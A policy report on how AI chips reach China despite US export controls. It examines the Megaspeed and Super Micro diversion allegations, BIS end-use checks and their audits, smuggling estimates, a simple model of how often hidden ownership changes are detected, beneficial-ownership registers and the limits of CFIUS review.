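Some American politicians thought BIS had waited too long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was not yet on the list, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and tried to avoid selling to "pass-through shell companies".

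The criminal charges followed on 8 December in a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and can add defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names the new defendant as Shuwei Shao. The other two had faced charges since March. Yih-Shyan Liaw helped to found Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang used to work there as a sales manager.

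Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) adds that, according to the indictment, Shao owns and runs a Chinese electronics company affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The three men allegedly conspired to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers, a figure that covers the whole scheme rather than just Megaspeed's share.

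Two of the alleged methods affect how much the earlier checks can be trusted. Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to conceal that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If so, Nvidia and Super Micro could have supplied Megaspeed without its name appearing in their sales records. The conspirators also allegedly used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. An inspector who counted cabinets without testing the machines or reading the chips' serial numbers could have missed the substitution. The allegation doesn't show that anyone used replicas at Megaspeed's own sites.

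These are allegations, and the defendants have not stood trial. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. A fourth man, former Super Micro contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, before prosecutors announced the charges involving Megaspeed. Super Micro, which also faces no charges, says "three rogue individuals" got around its compliance procedures.

Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the indictment. In November it had said that it operates lawfully and follows American export controls, and that an American law firm would count its chips and review its compliance. That count could help explain the reported shortfall, especially if the law firm publishes its results and an outsider can check the serial numbers. Nvidia said after the indictment that it was cooperating with the government. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had told Congress that he had seen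 no evidence of such a diversion, and Nvidia had delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export-control violations.

Singapore's investigation is still open, and accounts differ on what it covers. China Money Network, citing the Indian broadcaster WION, describes an inquiry into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, while Tom's Hardware mentions possible export-control violations. Lying to a supplier about who will receive the goods can be fraud, so Singapore might be able to prosecute such a lie without proving a breach of American law.

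### Who controlled Megaspeed after the sale?

The main reason to doubt that Tan took control in November 2023 is that Alice Huang apparently continued to run the company. Her registered directorship had ended, but according to Tom's Hardware's account of a New York Times report, she was leading Megaspeed in 2024, and the American government called her the company's chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 but has not explained what position she held until then.

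New owners often keep a company's existing chief executive, but two later descriptions of Alice Huang suggest that she was an owner herself. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her the "controlling shareholder", which conflicts with Swiftdata's registered ownership. The indictment refers to an unnamed "Owner-1" of Megaspeed, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was Alice Huang. Prosecutors may have evidence that she remained the owner after November 2023, or the label may refer to her part in the earlier ownership through Huang Le Limited.

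C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, also examined Megaspeed's owners. It concluded that the company has a "web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. That "may" is more cautious than the wording elsewhere in the same summary, where C4ADS writes that restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users through the three pathways it studied, including opaque ownership, and that its findings "almost certainly" understate the volume. The statement about the owners is a reason for further inquiry, but it does not establish that someone in China controls Megaspeed. Its reference to several beneficial owners does fit poorly with the account in which Tan owns everything through Swiftdata.

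Swiftdata moved its registered address in April 2026, and a reporter who visited the new address in November found an interior design firm there, according to Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. A holding company needs little office space, so this is weaker evidence than it might be if Swiftdata claimed to run data centres there. Tan's whereabouts are unclear.

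Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. The registered ownership is consistent with that, but if Tan held the shares as a nominee, Nvidia's statement could still be wrong about who controlled the company.

American officials also suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. China's embassy has called the allegations groundless smears, and Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over alleged ties to China. Such links, if they exist, would not show who owned Megaspeed's shares or where its chips went.

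### What a check on each sale date would have found

The two sales, Tan's position and Alice Huang's continued role are evidence about who owns and controls Megaspeed, while the reported shortfall, the alleged shipments and the replica servers are evidence about whether chips were diverted. Hidden Chinese control and diversion could each occur without the other, since a genuine Singaporean owner could smuggle chips, and a company under hidden Chinese control could keep every chip in Malaysia and rent it out lawfully. The two questions are connected because Shao is accused of both paying for the servers and sending them to China, and someone who pays for a company's servers may have a good deal of influence over it.

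A check in March 2023 would have found a games company's subsidiary with a new name and a new owner, who had the same name as the incoming managing director. It would probably have found few chips, if any. Bloomberg counts $4.6 billion of imports by Megaspeed starting in 2023, although C4ADS gives the same total for 2022 to 2025. The headquarters test did not yet exist, so even an openly Chinese owner would not have triggered it.

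The owner's location mattered much more by the second sale, because BIS introduced the headquarters test that same month. If Megaspeed had still belonged to 7Road, its suppliers would have needed a licence to send it advanced chips anywhere. The same would have been true under Huang Le Limited if that company was headquartered in China. With Swiftdata as its parent, Megaspeed passed the test. The company register would show the same entry for a genuine sale to a Singaporean, which was lawful, as for a sale to a nominee to evade the test.

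An investigator who looked beyond the register in November 2023 could have noticed that Swiftdata was brand new, had one director and was buying a company with little cash, but many honest start-ups look like that. It would have been more useful to ask who had paid for the shares, who would pay for the chips and what Alice Huang would do next. Tan could have said that Huang was leaving, and the investigator would have had to check again in 2024 to find out whether she had.

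## How often are such changes detected, and how late?

Nobody knows what share of the ownership changes that give a restricted party control of a company holding controlled chips come to officials' attention. Calculating this detection rate would require a count of all such changes, and therefore a list of every company with controlled chips, who controlled each one when it bought them, and who controls it now. Neither BIS nor any research group appears to have published such a list or estimated the rate.

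Even the list of holders is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and nobody could take over one of those companies unnoticed. The remaining 29 percent includes smaller operators like the invented Meranti Compute. Epoch AI groups most of them as "Other" and has no full breakdown. It also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, which is good enough for estimating who has the most chips but wouldn't reveal that a Malaysian company's parent had been sold.

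The number of detected changes is uncertain too, because officials may know of cases that never became public. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a source's claim that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce", and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If the claim is true, a count of criminal charges and Entity List entries would understate how many cases investigators have found.

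### What BIS checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, in which officials assess a foreign buyer before the goods leave, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which they confirm that the buyer has the goods and uses them as intended. Earlier totals were lower. BIS recorded 2,988 checks over fiscal years 2022 and 2023 together, and its officers abroad made just over 1,400 in fiscal year 2024, according to the text of a bill on Congress.wiki. The annual report has no separate figure for checks on AI chips.

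Officers stationed abroad made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of them in June 2025. With that many officers, each would have made roughly 135 checks over the year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted money for 65, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony to Congress by the under secretary who runs the agency.

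According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a check begins when a specialist picks out a shipment that looks risky and notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of diversion or misuse. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or could not be found.

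None of these ratings records who owns the buyer. If a share sale is not a transfer, Meranti Compute would still qualify for a "favorable" rating after a Chinese company bought its parent, as long as the chips kept running for the same customers. The officer may well ask about the new owner, but the procedure the auditors describe does not depend on the answer.

Each check starts from a shipment, so it can also come at the wrong time to find a takeover. The auditors interviewed eight specialists and found that each searched a different period, with one looking at transactions 12 months old and another going back as far as five years. If a family sells its data-centre company three years after the last chips arrive, a specialist who looks back only 12 months will not select the company for a check after the sale.

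The audit covered checks related to Russia and Belarus. Of 676 such checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officials rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the nearly 20 percent rated unfavorable or unverified as evidence that its checks work. Visits to suspicious buyers do turn up problems, but BIS can't tell from these results how many it missed among the buyers it didn't visit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

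A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), reports that BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS reasonably objected to this kind of comparison because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many, such as farm goods, pose little risk. A more useful figure would be the share of companies holding controlled chips that receive a visit each year, but calculating it would again require a list of the holders.

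The China audit also found long delays after BIS selected a shipment for verification. Of the 642 verifications that BIS opened for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. In 13 cases, staff had not put the Chinese parties on a watch list despite an unsatisfactory result. An officer who reported a suspicious new owner could therefore wait a year or more for BIS to act.

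### Why smuggling estimates do not answer the question

There is much more research on smuggled chips than on companies that change hands, and some of it counts individual transactions. C4ADS, whose work on Megaspeed's owners covered one of three pathways to China, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one server with eight processors.

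The remaining pathway is procurement by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. One buyer, a state institute under China's industry ministry, ordered four Nvidia A100 chips. The chips were often part of large orders with many other products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia's goods.

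These are minimum counts because C4ADS could include only the chips that appeared in the documents it had. They also have little to do with changes of control. A university in China is a forbidden destination for restricted chips no matter who owns the reseller, and a processor that goes from Malaysia to Hong Kong is no longer held by the company that imported it.

Trade statistics suggest much larger flows than the shipments C4ADS traced. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI. The gap is about 240 times the value of the shipments C4ADS traced. Smuggling could explain it, but so could differences in how countries classify and value the same goods. Neither country's figures include chips that stay in Malaysia under a new owner.

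Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to estimate that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, based partly on 132 advertisements for restricted chips on Chinese websites.

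Epoch AI combined two methods to make its estimate. One multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The other starts from 12 alleged cases of diversion, which together involve the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly 90 percent of that total. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases.

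To estimate the total number of smuggled chips from the number found, Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate. It used a central value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud that put detection at 25 and 33 percent. This is probably the closest thing to a published detection rate for AI chips, but it is an informed guess about smuggling. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent.

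The 25 percent figure does not apply to changes of control. Smugglers have to move goods and find buyers, which leaves evidence, and Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. A concealed owner can keep the same chips in the same building for years without doing anything that a customs officer or a journalist could notice.

Megaspeed shows how different the two quantities can be. It imported at least 136,000 processors, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes the apparent shortfall of 50,000. If a hidden Chinese owner controlled Megaspeed, that owner would also have controlled the other 86,000, which a smuggling estimate leaves out. Epoch AI also excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Its list may count some chips twice, because it treats the Super Micro and Megaspeed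 cases as separate, and prosecutors have since connected them.

Only one published figure directly concerns ownership. *US closes loophole* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had probably bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. If so, ownership-driven leakage could be as large as smuggling. But the figure is one person's guess, and it doesn't measure changes of control, because these subsidiaries already had Chinese parents when they ordered the chips. It suggests that suppliers and officials can overlook a Chinese parent even when nobody is hiding it.

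### How long the known cases took

Alpi Aviation, an Italian maker of drones and light aircraft, is a well-documented example of a takeover that officials discovered late. The Italian air force had used an Alpi drone for reconnaissance in Afghanistan. In July 2018 Mars Information Technology, a Hong Kong company, bought 75 percent of Alpi for about €4 million, according to *China quietly took control of Italian military drone maker*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Mars was a few months old. Italian police later traced the ownership through several layers of holding companies and concluded that the real owners were two Chinese state-owned companies (Defense News, 2021).

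Italian law was much stricter about such sales than the EAR are. A defence company needed the government's permission even to negotiate with a buyer from outside the European Union. According to The Wire China (2021), Alpi's executives allegedly failed to notify the government for two years, and police discovered the sale by accident while investigating Alpi's unauthorised use of a military airfield.

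The police had learned of the sale by 8 March 2021. ANSA's *Drone parts co raided over Iran embargo breach* (2021) describes a search that day at an aircraft-parts maker. The article doesn't name the company, but the 75 percent Hong Kong owner, the year of the purchase and the use of a military runway all match Alpi. The police therefore took between two years and two years and eight months to discover the sale. In September 2021 they referred six people to prosecutors over suspected breaches of the laws on arms exports and strategic companies, according to Decode39's *Italian drone maker under investigation after Chinese takeover*. Alpi said the sale had been transparent and the price fair. The government annulled the sale on 10 March 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which tracks foreign interference. That was almost three years and eight months after the sale.

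Much of the information had been public in China for most of that time. One of the buyers described the investment on its website, and the law firm Dentons announced its part in the deal in March 2019. Chinese media reported a plan to move Alpi's production to Wuxi. An Italian official who searched for Alpi's name in Chinese could have found the new owners about eight months after the sale. But the Italian government might not have stopped the sale even if it had known earlier. Francesca Ghiretti, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told The Wire China that the government would probably have let the deal go ahead in 2018, when relations with China were good.

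Alpi's ownership became unclear again when Mars's stake passed to a new buyer. Citing notarial deeds that journalists had obtained, Decode39 reported that the buyer had pledged the shares back to Mars, which would continue to make the decisions. If the report is right, anyone who looked up Alpi's shareholders would have seen a new name and might have concluded that Mars no longer had any influence.

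Megaspeed came under suspicion sooner. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, the year after its sale to a Singaporean owner. Late that year, according to Tom's Hardware, BIS inspectors in Malaysia found Nvidia servers in sealed crates when they should have been running. The department has said only that "suspicious activity" prompted the investigation, so the sale may have played no part. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until three years after the sale. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the company after November 2023, so it is too early to call this a detected change of control.

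In other cases, the companies announced the change themselves. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company with large sites in Malaysia, used to be the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS. It sold new shares to outside investors, which reduced GDS's stake to about 36 percent by the end of 2024. GDS is listed in New York and Hong Kong and disclosed the separation to its shareholders. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong satellite operator that uses American-built satellites, has had the Chinese state-owned group CITIC as a shareholder since 1988. AsiaSat was also listed when the American investment firm Carlyle bought General Electric's stake in 2015, and the purchase was public.

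| Company | Change | When officials could or did learn of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpi Aviation | Sale to a Hong Kong company, July 2018 | Two years to two years and eight months later | Police inquiry into the use of an airfield |
| Megaspeed | Sale to a Singapore company, November 2023 | Investigation opened in 2024; hidden control not established | "Suspicious activity", not described further |
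| DayOne | New shares reduced GDS's stake, 2024 | At once | Company disclosures |
| AsiaSat | Carlyle bought General Electric's stake, 2015 | At once | Company disclosures |

These four cases are far too few to support an average, and they differ in what the buyers had to hide. The DayOne and AsiaSat cases mainly show that a change of control can be large, important and entirely public. An agency could learn of such deals from stock-exchange filings, but it would still have to determine whether the company held chips subject to export controls.

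Smuggling cases can also take years to reach court, even though they leave more evidence than a change of ownership does. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two people in California allegedly began exporting Nvidia chips to China in October 2022. Prosecutors charged them in August 2025, almost three years later. Investigators reconstructed the exports from shipping and payment records. The sale of a holding company also creates payment records, but usually no shipping records, and the money may never pass through a country whose authorities are looking for it.

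Any average of known delays would also be too short, because it leaves out the takeovers that are still hidden. For example, the concealed takeovers of 2024 that officials had discovered by December 2026 necessarily took less than three years to find. Others from 2024 may take five years to find or may never be discovered.

Suppliers could shorten these delays if they kept checking their customers' owners. At present they mostly check before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald think thorough screening can expose hidden ownership at that stage but can't serve as continuous monitoring afterwards.

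### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how the frequency and quality of checks affect detection. All the inputs are invented, so the results are not estimates of what BIS achieves.

Suppose that 4 percent of the companies holding export-controlled chips get a new controlling owner each year. Over five years, 81.5 percent (0.96^5) would keep the same one, and the other 18.5 percent, or 185 of every 1,000 companies, would change hands at least once. Most of these changes would be harmless, but if one in 20 involved a concealed restricted buyer, officials would be looking for about nine companies.

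Now suppose that officials check 10 percent of holders each year, chosen at random, and that a check recognises a concealed change half the time. The chance of finding a given concealed change each year is 10 percent times 50 percent, or 5 percent. Over four years the chance is 1 − 0.95^4, which happens to be 18.5 percent again. If officials check 40 percent of holders each year, the annual chance rises to 20 percent and the four-year chance to 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent.

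| Holders checked each year | Chance that a check recognises the change | Found within four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 34% |
| 40% | 50% | 59% |
| 40% | 5% | 8% |

If a concealed takeover has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, discovery takes 20 years on average. At 20 percent, it takes five years. Cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, so in the model's low-check version, the chips would be obsolete before anyone discovered most of the concealed takeovers.

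Officials would also have had less time to find recent changes. Suppose that the takeovers are spread over five years and that officials can first check each one the year after it happens. By the end of the fifth year, they would have found only about 10 percent of the takeovers at the lower rate of checks, and 33 percent at the higher rate.

The two inputs that matter most are the share of holders checked and the chance that a check recognises the change. The two are multiplied together, so doubling either one has the same effect, and if either is close to zero, raising the other hardly helps. This is a serious problem for checks that only confirm where the chips are, which might have a 5 percent chance of revealing a new owner. At that rate, visiting 40 percent of holders every year would find only about 8 percent of the concealed changes in four years. The rate at which companies change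 hands affects how many cases officials miss, but not the share they find.

The model probably overestimates detection because it treats each check as independent. A nominee who convinces one inspector may well convince the next, because the documents and the story are the same. Suppose instead that half of all concealed changes are obvious to any inspector and the other half are invisible to all of them. Checking 40 percent of holders a year would then find 44 percent of concealed changes within four years rather than 59 percent, and extra visits could never raise the total above 50 percent. To find the rest, inspectors would need other evidence, such as loan agreements or records of who paid for the shares.

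Officials could make up for some of this by choosing which companies to visit. With 1,000 holders, checking 10 percent a year would take 100 visits, about 5 percent of the number of checks BIS made in fiscal year 2025. Checking 40 percent would take 400 visits, more than a fifth of that number. If officials knew which 185 companies had changed hands over the five years, they could visit all of them with less than half the visits needed to check 400 holders in a single year.

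## Why has the gap lasted?

BIS can't visit every chip-holding company that has changed hands, because nobody is generally required to tell it about such sales. This weakness dates back to at least 2016, when BIS was already treating listed companies' subsidiaries as separate. Kessler, who runs the agency, attributes its enforcement problems mainly to a lack of resources, and told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. That helps explain why BIS finds so few concealed takeovers, but not why a takeover can be lawful in the first place, or why the owners are so hard to identify even with plenty of time to look.

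### The case for listing names

Listing companies by name gives exporters a clear answer they can act on. An exporter enters the buyer's name into screening software, which compares it with the names, aliases and addresses on government lists and reports a match or no match. This takes seconds, so a distributor can do it for every order. Exporters need this certainty because they can be liable for supplying a listed company even if they didn't know it was listed. That rule would be harsh if they had no reliable way to find out which companies it covered.

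Listing companies by name also gives them some protection. A committee of several government departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It must have specific facts about each party, and the party can ask to be removed. If the restrictions covered every company that a listed party controls, thousands of exporters would have to judge who controls whom. One supplier might count a lender's veto over a company's choice of customers as control and refuse the sale, while another might ship the goods. A nervous supplier might refuse to sell to any company with a Chinese investor.

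This is a good defence of the present arrangement for ordinary goods, since a firm that sells flowmeters can't investigate the owners of every factory that orders one. It is much weaker for AI chips. An order of 8,000 H100s costs $240 million at about $30,000 each, so a supplier could spend weeks investigating the buyer's owners without noticeably raising the price.

Name screening cannot detect a takeover. If a supplier enters "Meranti Compute Sdn. Bhd." the day before the family sells its holding company and again the day after, the software reports no match both times. To detect the change, it would also need data linking each company to the people who direct it. Some firms sell such data, and *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) recommends commercial tools that "map corporate relationships". But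 vendors build these maps largely from company registers, filings and news reports, so the maps have the same gaps as those sources.

BIS did try to extend its lists beyond names with the Affiliates Rule, which it then suspended during trade talks with China.

### Who can see who owns a company

Suppose the family that owns Meranti Holdings held it through a company in the British Virgin Islands. A supplier tracing the owners could learn from the Malaysian registrar that Meranti Holdings is the shareholder, then buy a profile of Meranti Holdings from Singapore's registrar that names the Virgin Islands company. The supplier could go no further, because the Virgin Islands does not publish the shareholders of private companies. If the family then sold the Virgin Islands company, none of the records the supplier had seen would change.

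Many governments now collect better information in registers of beneficial owners, but outsiders can rarely use these registers. The table summarizes the general situation for private companies in several places that buy AI chips or host holding companies.

| Place | Who must report beneficial owners | Who can look them up |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Companies | Authorities, the owners and people they authorise |
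| Singapore | Companies | Authorities |
| United Arab Emirates | Companies | Authorities |
| British Virgin Islands | Companies | Authorities; the government has promised access for people with a "legitimate interest" |
| Cayman Islands | Companies | Authorities and approved applicants with a legitimate interest |
| United States | Only foreign companies registered to do business there | Authorities |

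Privacy is the main argument for keeping these registers closed. The European Union's highest court struck down general public access in 2022 because it intruded too far on owners' private lives, and wealthy owners sometimes have good reason to fear kidnapping or extortion. Police can still use a closed register in their own country, but BIS is a foreign agency in Singapore and Malaysia. It would have to ask the local authorities for help with each company, and would first need a reason to suspect that company.

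The United States has moved away from collecting this information about its own companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal register of owners, which national security officials could have searched. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. The exemption doesn't affect Meranti Compute, which never had to report. It matters more if a chain of ownership runs through Delaware, or if the buyer is an American company with a foreign parent, like Inspur's Californian subsidiary Aivres. But Aivres may not have had to report anyway, because the original law already excused large operating companies.

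If the suspected owner is Chinese, some of the best evidence will be in China. An Italian official who searched in Chinese could have identified Alpi Aviation's buyers in 2019, but this kind of research has since become harder. Several commercial databases of Chinese company records began restricting access from abroad in about 2022. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five employees. Investigators can still use local intermediaries or Hong Kong's public company register, but this takes longer and may put people at risk.

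### How easy is it to buy an untraceable company?

A register is useful only if the names in it are real. Someone who wants to hide their identity can buy a shell company from a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients. International standards require that authorities be able to find out who is behind such a company, which in practice usually means the provider must check its customer's identity.

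In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers that set up companies check their customers' identities. Around 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted to set up a company and valued confidentiality, and most asked what identity documents the provider would need. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

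They also varied the emails at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The baseline email came from a consultant in a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another version, the consultant worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption. In a third, the consultant worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and had a nationality that providers might associate with terrorism. Other emails mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

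In 48 percent of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. On average, a customer would have to approach about 12 providers in the international sample, or 11 in the United States, to get an offer that required no documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents.

Customers who seemed suspicious had only a little more trouble getting an untraceable company. Providers offered one in response to 8.7 percent of the baseline emails, 8.9 percent of those that suggested corruption, and 5.4 percent of those that suggested terrorism. When the consultant offered extra money, the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. But offers that required no identification also fell, to 6 percent, so the money made providers less strict without making untraceable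 companies easier to get.

Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the rich countries of the OECD. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a peer-reviewed version of the research covering 1,639 firms, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found OECD providers less compliant. A supplier may therefore have more reason to worry about a customer's parent company in Delaware than about one in the Virgin Islands.

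The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a little over 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. More encouragingly, refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Because the second experiment used a different and larger pool of providers, the team can't be sure that standards fell, but it found no sign that they had improved despite a decade of stricter laws.

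Registers of beneficial owners spread during that decade, but many recorded whatever companies reported without checking it. Findley and colleagues point out that the British register had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring identity checks in November 2025, but confirming that a nominee is a real person doesn't reveal whose instructions the nominee follows.

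The experiments are limited evidence about chip companies. The researchers stopped once they had an offer, and some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The emails were also about new companies. When the owner of an existing shell company sells it, the provider that formed it may never deal with the buyer, so the record of who owns it could be wrong even if the provider did everything properly at the start.

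A chip supplier can't safely assume that its customer's bank has identified the owner. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a follow-up study in which banks and other financial firms still accepted customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

### Sales outside American review

If BIS learned that the family was about to sell its Virgin Islands company to a buyer in Shenzhen, American merger review would be unlikely to help. It concerns competition and generally exempts deals between foreigners unless the target has substantial sales or assets in the United States.

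The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, and the president can block a deal on its advice. Its definition of control covers contracts, board seats and informal arrangements as well as shares. But it can review only takeovers of U.S. businesses, some minority investments in sensitive American businesses, and some purchases of land. A "U.S. business" is one engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, so the takeover of a Malaysian company that has merely bought American chips is outside the committee's authority.

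CFIUS can sometimes affect a sale between foreigners if the target has a connection to the United States. In 2016 a Chinese-owned company tried to buy Aixtron, a German maker of chip-manufacturing equipment with a subsidiary in California. President Obama prohibited the purchase of the American business, and the buyer abandoned the whole deal. In 2021 CFIUS objected to a Chinese firm's purchase of Magnachip, and that deal collapsed too. Magnachip did nearly all its work in South Korea but had a Delaware parent company listed in New York.

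If Meranti Holdings had a sales subsidiary in California, CFIUS could review the effect of the sale on that subsidiary and might gain some influence over the rest of the deal. To avoid this, a seller could close or sell the subsidiary well beforehand, although CFIUS can act against transactions designed to evade its review.

CFIUS already treats takeovers of some American companies much like exports. A foreign buyer must notify CFIUS before acquiring certain rights in a company that makes or develops critical technology, if sending that technology to the buyer or its major owners would need an export licence. But this duty applies only to U.S. businesses, and a data centre doesn't make or develop AI chips just by using them.

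The countries where the companies are based could review such sales themselves. Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act 2024 requires government approval for large changes of ownership in companies that ministers have designated as critical. The first nine designated companies were mainly in defence and energy. Ministers can also intervene over a company they haven't designated if it has acted against Singapore's national security, but a sale that worries the US government doesn't necessarily threaten Singapore. An ordinary holding company such as Meranti Holdings would probably need no approval.

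Malaysia once required approval for many foreign takeovers, mainly to protect ethnic Malay ownership of businesses, but largely abolished the requirement in 2009 to attract investment. It still has rules for particular industries, such as banking. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025) quotes Malaysia's trade ministry as saying that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". The ministry added that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. A month later Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, but these permits do not apply to the sale of a company that keeps its chips in Johor.

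There is a reasonable case for these territorial limits. If the United States claimed a right to approve the sale of any foreign company that owned American goods, China could claim the same right over companies that use Chinese goods. Host governments would also have to explain to investors why a foreign agency could veto a sale between two people who had never been to the United States. The case is weaker when the United States attaches terms to the chips before export, since a buyer who objects to the terms can decline to buy.

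### BIS's money, staff and software

BIS is small relative to the trade it oversees. Megaspeed's reported imports of $4.6 billion were about 20 times BIS's $235 million budget for fiscal year 2026. The administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides the full amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million, about 76 percent more than the 2026 budget.

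According to Kessler, most of the new money would go to enforcement, raising its budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. But Avellar and Grunewald think $450 million would not fully make up for BIS's lack of resources.

Only part of BIS's earlier growth went to export controls. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that it gained 182 positions. But 104 of those went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, for example by restricting Chinese software in cars. The enforcement division grew from 171 positions to 247, while the licensing division grew by one, from 217 to 218. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* puts that division's workload at more than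 30,000 licence applications a year, or about 140 for each employee.

BIS may also struggle to spend a sudden budget increase well. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan for the whole bureau since 2016. About 9 percent of BIS positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024.

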